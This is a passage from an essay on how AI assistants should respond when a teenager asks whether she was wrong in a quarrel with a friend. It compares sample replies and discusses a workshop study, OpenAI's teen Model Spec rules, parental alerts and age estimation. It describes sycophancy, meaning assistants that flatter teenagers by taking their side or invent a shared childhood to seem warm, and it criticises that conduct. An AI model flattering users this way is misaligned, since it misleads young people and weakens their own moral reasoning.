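> "What made you tell her? How do you think your friend felt when she found out? Would you have wanted her to do that to you?"

Now Maya has to give her own reasons and think about her friend. But the last question has only one decent answer, so the assistant has in effect given a verdict without saying so. Maya may also type "idk" and close the app.

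A mixed reply works better over two messages, because if the assistant asks for her view and gives its own at the same time, she can skip to the end. It might begin:

> "That sounds like a miserable few days. I'll tell you what I think, but first, why did you tell her? And had your friend asked you to keep it to yourself?"

Maya answers that her friend never said it was a secret. It was about her parents splitting up, and Maya hoped the other girl would be nicer to her if she knew. The assistant could then write:

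> "I can see you wanted to help. I've only heard your side, but she may feel that people are discussing her family and she never got a say in it. I think telling was a mistake, because it was up to her who knew, even if she never called it a secret. Have I missed anything? You know her, so you'll be better than me at working out what to say."

In this answer, the assistant gives Maya a chance to explain herself, offers what it admits is a guess at her friend's view, and gives a reason she can dispute or use again. It doesn't comfort her by saying she did nothing wrong, and it doesn't write the apology for her.

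The mixed reply has drawbacks too. It takes longer, and a girl who wants an answer may resent being asked what she thinks. If she writes "just tell me", the assistant should answer. Its opinion may also sway her regardless of the reasons it gives, as advice swayed the adults deciding about the laptop.

If the teenager argues back by saying that her friend had already told several other people, the assistant should reconsider, because that is a new fact. If she only repeats that she meant well, it should keep its opinion and accept that they disagree.

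### The same advice in a warmer voice

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where experts from AI companies, child-safety organisations and universities tried out replies to test messages. One very similar message came from an imaginary teenager who had fought with a best friend because the friend got jealous whenever the teenager talked to anyone else.

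Participants wrote two replies that gave the same practical advice: talk when both friends were calm, explain the problem without blame, and set a boundary if it kept happening. The plainer reply ended by suggesting that the teenager talk to a trusted adult. In the warmer one, the AI claimed to have been through the same thing at that age and ended by asking what the friend said next, so that they could plan the teenager's reply together. Participants consistently thought the warmer reply was riskier. If Maya got that reply, she might report to the assistant after every conversation with her friend.

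Neither version asked the teenager what had happened. Both supplied a script in which the teenager feels pressured and the friend has to stop "controlling" who they talk to, but one line about jealousy is little basis for that. The friend may have felt left out after eating lunch alone for two weeks, for example. The participants were studying tone and deliberately kept the advice fixed, so they may not have meant it as a model answer. Still, they agreed elsewhere that an AI should be cautious when it knows little about a situation, so it is striking how easily the friend's side was left out.

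The exercise gathered expert opinion, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that it cannot prove long-term effects. Participants wrote the replies themselves instead of collecting them from real products. The experts included Thao Ha, Sameer Hinduja and Pilyoung Kim, so the group's agreement is not independent of the research these three have published on teenagers and AI.

### What each behaviour is for

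The mixed reply combines several behaviours, some with better evidence than others. In the table, "direct" means researchers measured young people's moral reasoning when parents, friends or teachers behaved this way. "Indirect" means the evidence concerns a related behaviour, another age group or a different outcome. None of the direct evidence comes from studies of assistants.

| Behaviour | What it offers the teenager | Support |
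|---|---|---|
| Asking for her view first | Practice in putting her own reasons into words | Direct: reasoning developed faster when parents drew out a child's opinions, though the questions may not have been the cause |
| Presenting the absent person's view | Something to weigh against her own account | Indirect: approving replies, which tended to leave this view out, made adults less willing to mend a quarrel |
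| Disagreeing openly | A challenge to her reasons | Direct but mixed: challenge from friends seemed to help, while challenge from parents helped only if it was mild and warm |
| Giving reasons | Reasoning a little ahead of her own | Direct but mixed: it helped when it came from supportive parents, but prepared arguments alone did little lasting good |
| Pointing to people | Argument with equals, and responsibility for putting things right | Indirect: peer discussion helps, but a teenager may ignore a suggestion to have one |
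| Stepping back over time | Practice in judging alone | Only argued, by analogy with teaching mathematics |

Stepping back would mean doing less for Maya as she gets better at judging. The first time she asks about a quarrel, the assistant might explain its full reasoning. By the fourth time, it could ask for her answer and mention only what she had overlooked, such as, once again, what the other girl knew. Later it might suggest that she decide first and come back only if she is still unsure.

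To do this, the assistant would have to remember the teenager's earlier quarrels with her friends, so a company would keep a record of them. Neugnot-Cerioli wants companies to collect and keep as little of this material as possible, since AI can infer a lot about a young person from what she types.

### When a plain answer should come first

In some cases, the mixed reply would be a serious mistake.

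If a friend has told Maya that he plans to kill himself, the assistant should urge her to tell an adult now, and tell her whom to call if he is in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. It should urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources when risk is imminent, and take extra care when they ask for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret.

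Asking a teenager to consider the other person's perspective, which is otherwise recommended, can be harmful when the teenager describes abuse. If a girl writes that her coach touches her and calls it their secret, asking how the coach might see it would be cruel. The assistant should tell her that it isn't her fault and that she doesn't have to keep the secret. It should also be careful with the usual advice to talk to a parent, because in some cases the abuser may be a parent. It should name other people who could help, such as a teacher, a doctor or a child-protection helpline.

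A plain answer should also come first when the asker is about to do serious harm. If a boy wants to post an ex-girlfriend's private pictures, the assistant should tell him not to, then explain why. In many countries, sharing a sexual image of someone under 18 is a crime even if the sharer is also under 18. The assistant should tell him this, and ask where he lives if the legal answer depends on it.

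The first message often doesn't show which kind of case it is. "My friend told me something and I don't know if I should tell" could be about a crush or an overdose. The assistant should first ask whether anyone might get hurt, before asking for Maya's opinion. But it should not treat every quarrel as an emergency, or teenagers will learn to leave out the details that matter.

### Privacy and the adults in her life

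An assistant can suggest that Maya talk to her mother, but if it told her mother itself, it would take that decision away from Maya. That is justified when someone's life is at risk, but not when two 15-year-olds have fallen out. Maya may be asking an assistant because she doesn't want her mother to know yet. If she thought her parents could read the conversation, she might describe the quarrel less honestly and get worse advice.

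OpenAI's current arrangements roughly follow this distinction. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes alerting them if there are signs of possible self-harm or if the company has closed the teenager's account over violent threats. A month later, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders and promised to limit what the alerts reveal. Parents can manage parts of the account but cannot read private chats, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (2026).

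The American Psychological Association (APA) leans further towards supervision. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote in a statement for OpenAI's 2025 announcement that young people's experiences with AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults". His reasons were to encourage them to look critically at what AI offers and to develop independent thinking. Close supervision could work against independent thinking if it means reading everything a 16-year-old types. Talking with her about how she uses AI serves both aims better. Maya's father could ask whether the assistant ever tells her she is wrong, without asking what the quarrel was about.

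Evans also asked developers to be more protective of younger users, and Neugnot-Cerioli bases the same point on children's rights. Under the principle of "evolving capacities", young people should gain freedom as they become able to use it. An assistant might therefore suggest involving an adult more often to a 13-year-old than to a 17-year-old. However, ChatGPT for Teens is a single product for ages 13 to 17, and resistance to friends' influence changes a good deal over those years.

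### What the companies ask of their assistants

The most relevant rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The under-18 principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 rest on four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals;
- to encourage offline relationships and other trusted sources of help;
- to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults;
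- to be open about what they can expect.

The second supports sending Maya back to her friend. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had gone further and that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or imply that it has feelings. That would rule out the invented childhood in the workshop's warmer reply.

When OpenAI announced these rules, it did not discuss what ChatGPT should do when a teenager asks who was in the wrong. It did say that if a teenager seems to be dodging an assignment, ChatGPT can steer her to Study Mode, which uses guiding questions and step-by-step help. Maya could get this help with an algebra problem, but OpenAI describes nothing similar for working through a quarrel. The subjects OpenAI lists for its published under-18 tests include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not flattery or one-sided moral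 advice.

The October 2026 revision comes closer to the question, though it applies to users of every age. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, and a quarrel like Maya's seems to be one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes. One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one just because they would like to hear it.

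Taken seriously, this rules out the first reply to Maya, because she asked whether she had done wrong and didn't ask anyone to take her side. It leaves a loophole, since if she writes "be on my side", she has openly asked for that perspective. Even then, an assistant could offer her sympathy without pretending that her friend has no case.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about requests people may later regret, such as help with an angry email. Under that passage, the model may point out consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they will eventually want as their decision. The mixed reply treats Maya's apology similarly. But the passage concerns what users want done, so it does not settle whether ChatGPT should tell Maya that she was wrong.

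Mowshowitz thinks many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which it had classed as matters of style. If Walker's findings about warm parents apply to assistants, kindness is more than a matter of style for a hurt 15-year-old. OpenAI did keep "care" among its five values, and Newsroom America reports that it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. In Maya's case, those people include her friend. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

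Anthropic, by contrast, requires users of Claude to be at least 18, though an age limit does little for a 15-year-old who gives a false date of birth. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec. A model with good character might handle an unforeseen quarrel better than one that follows a list of rules. But parents and researchers can more easily check whether a model has followed a specific rule, such as never claiming to have had a childhood.

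### What stands in the way

Users prefer assistants that take their side, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the mixed reply. Neugnot-Cerioli describes such incentives as misaligned with young people's interests. Companies can weaken these incentives. OpenAI notes in *Strong Teen Safety Protections* that it does not currently show teenagers advertisements, which removes one reason to keep them talking. But it still benefits if they become paying customers as adults, and that interest fits poorly with selling an assistant that steps back as Maya improves.

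Flattery is also hard to measure. The workshop participants agreed that an AI should not be so agreeable by default that it discourages reflection. But when they tried to rate replies, their categories did not reliably separate a supportive tone from agreement, flattery and real help with thinking. "That sounds like a miserable few days" and "you did nothing wrong" are both warm, but only the second misleads Maya. A company that penalised all warmth would make its assistant colder without making it more honest.

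Another obstacle is working out a user's age. OpenAI gives people the teenage version of ChatGPT if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. When it is unsure, it treats them as teenagers. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) cautions that these predictions have limits. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the software recognises 90 percent of the teenagers but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for teenagers. Then 100 teenagers would get the adult version and 450 adults would get the teenage one. More cautious software would give fewer teenagers the adult version but more adults the teenage one. Asking everyone for identity documents would reduce both errors, but users would lose some privacy.

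Not knowing a user's age matters less for moral advice than for sexual content, because a 40-year-old who has fallen out with his brother would lose little by getting the mixed reply meant for teenagers. A company could make that reply the default for all ages and let adults ask for something shorter. It would still need to know which users are children to send parental alerts and take special care with secrets.

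Disagreement between families is a harder problem. Most parents would accept an assistant's view that Maya should not have passed on the news about her friend's parents. They would disagree about how it should answer a 16-year-old who asks whether it is wrong to lie to her parents about a boyfriend they have forbidden her to see. Some would expect any responsible adviser to tell her to obey, while others would be appalled if the assistant did so. Neugnot-Cerioli reports a related concern from an international discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, where participants warned that Western assumptions about adolescence and autonomy do not hold everywhere.

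The assistant could refuse to give opinions on such questions, but that would leave her without a view to argue with. It could instead set out what each side cares about, including her parents' trust, her safety and her freedom to choose her friends, and ask how she would respond to each. It could be firm where nearly all families agree, such as that she should tell a trusted adult if the boyfriend frightens her. Where families differ, it could give an opinion only if she asks, and explain that many thoughtful people would disagree.

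Even this approach is not neutral, because the assistant treats the matter as hers to decide when it invites her to weigh her parents' rule against her own reasons. Some parents would object to that more than to any answer it gave.
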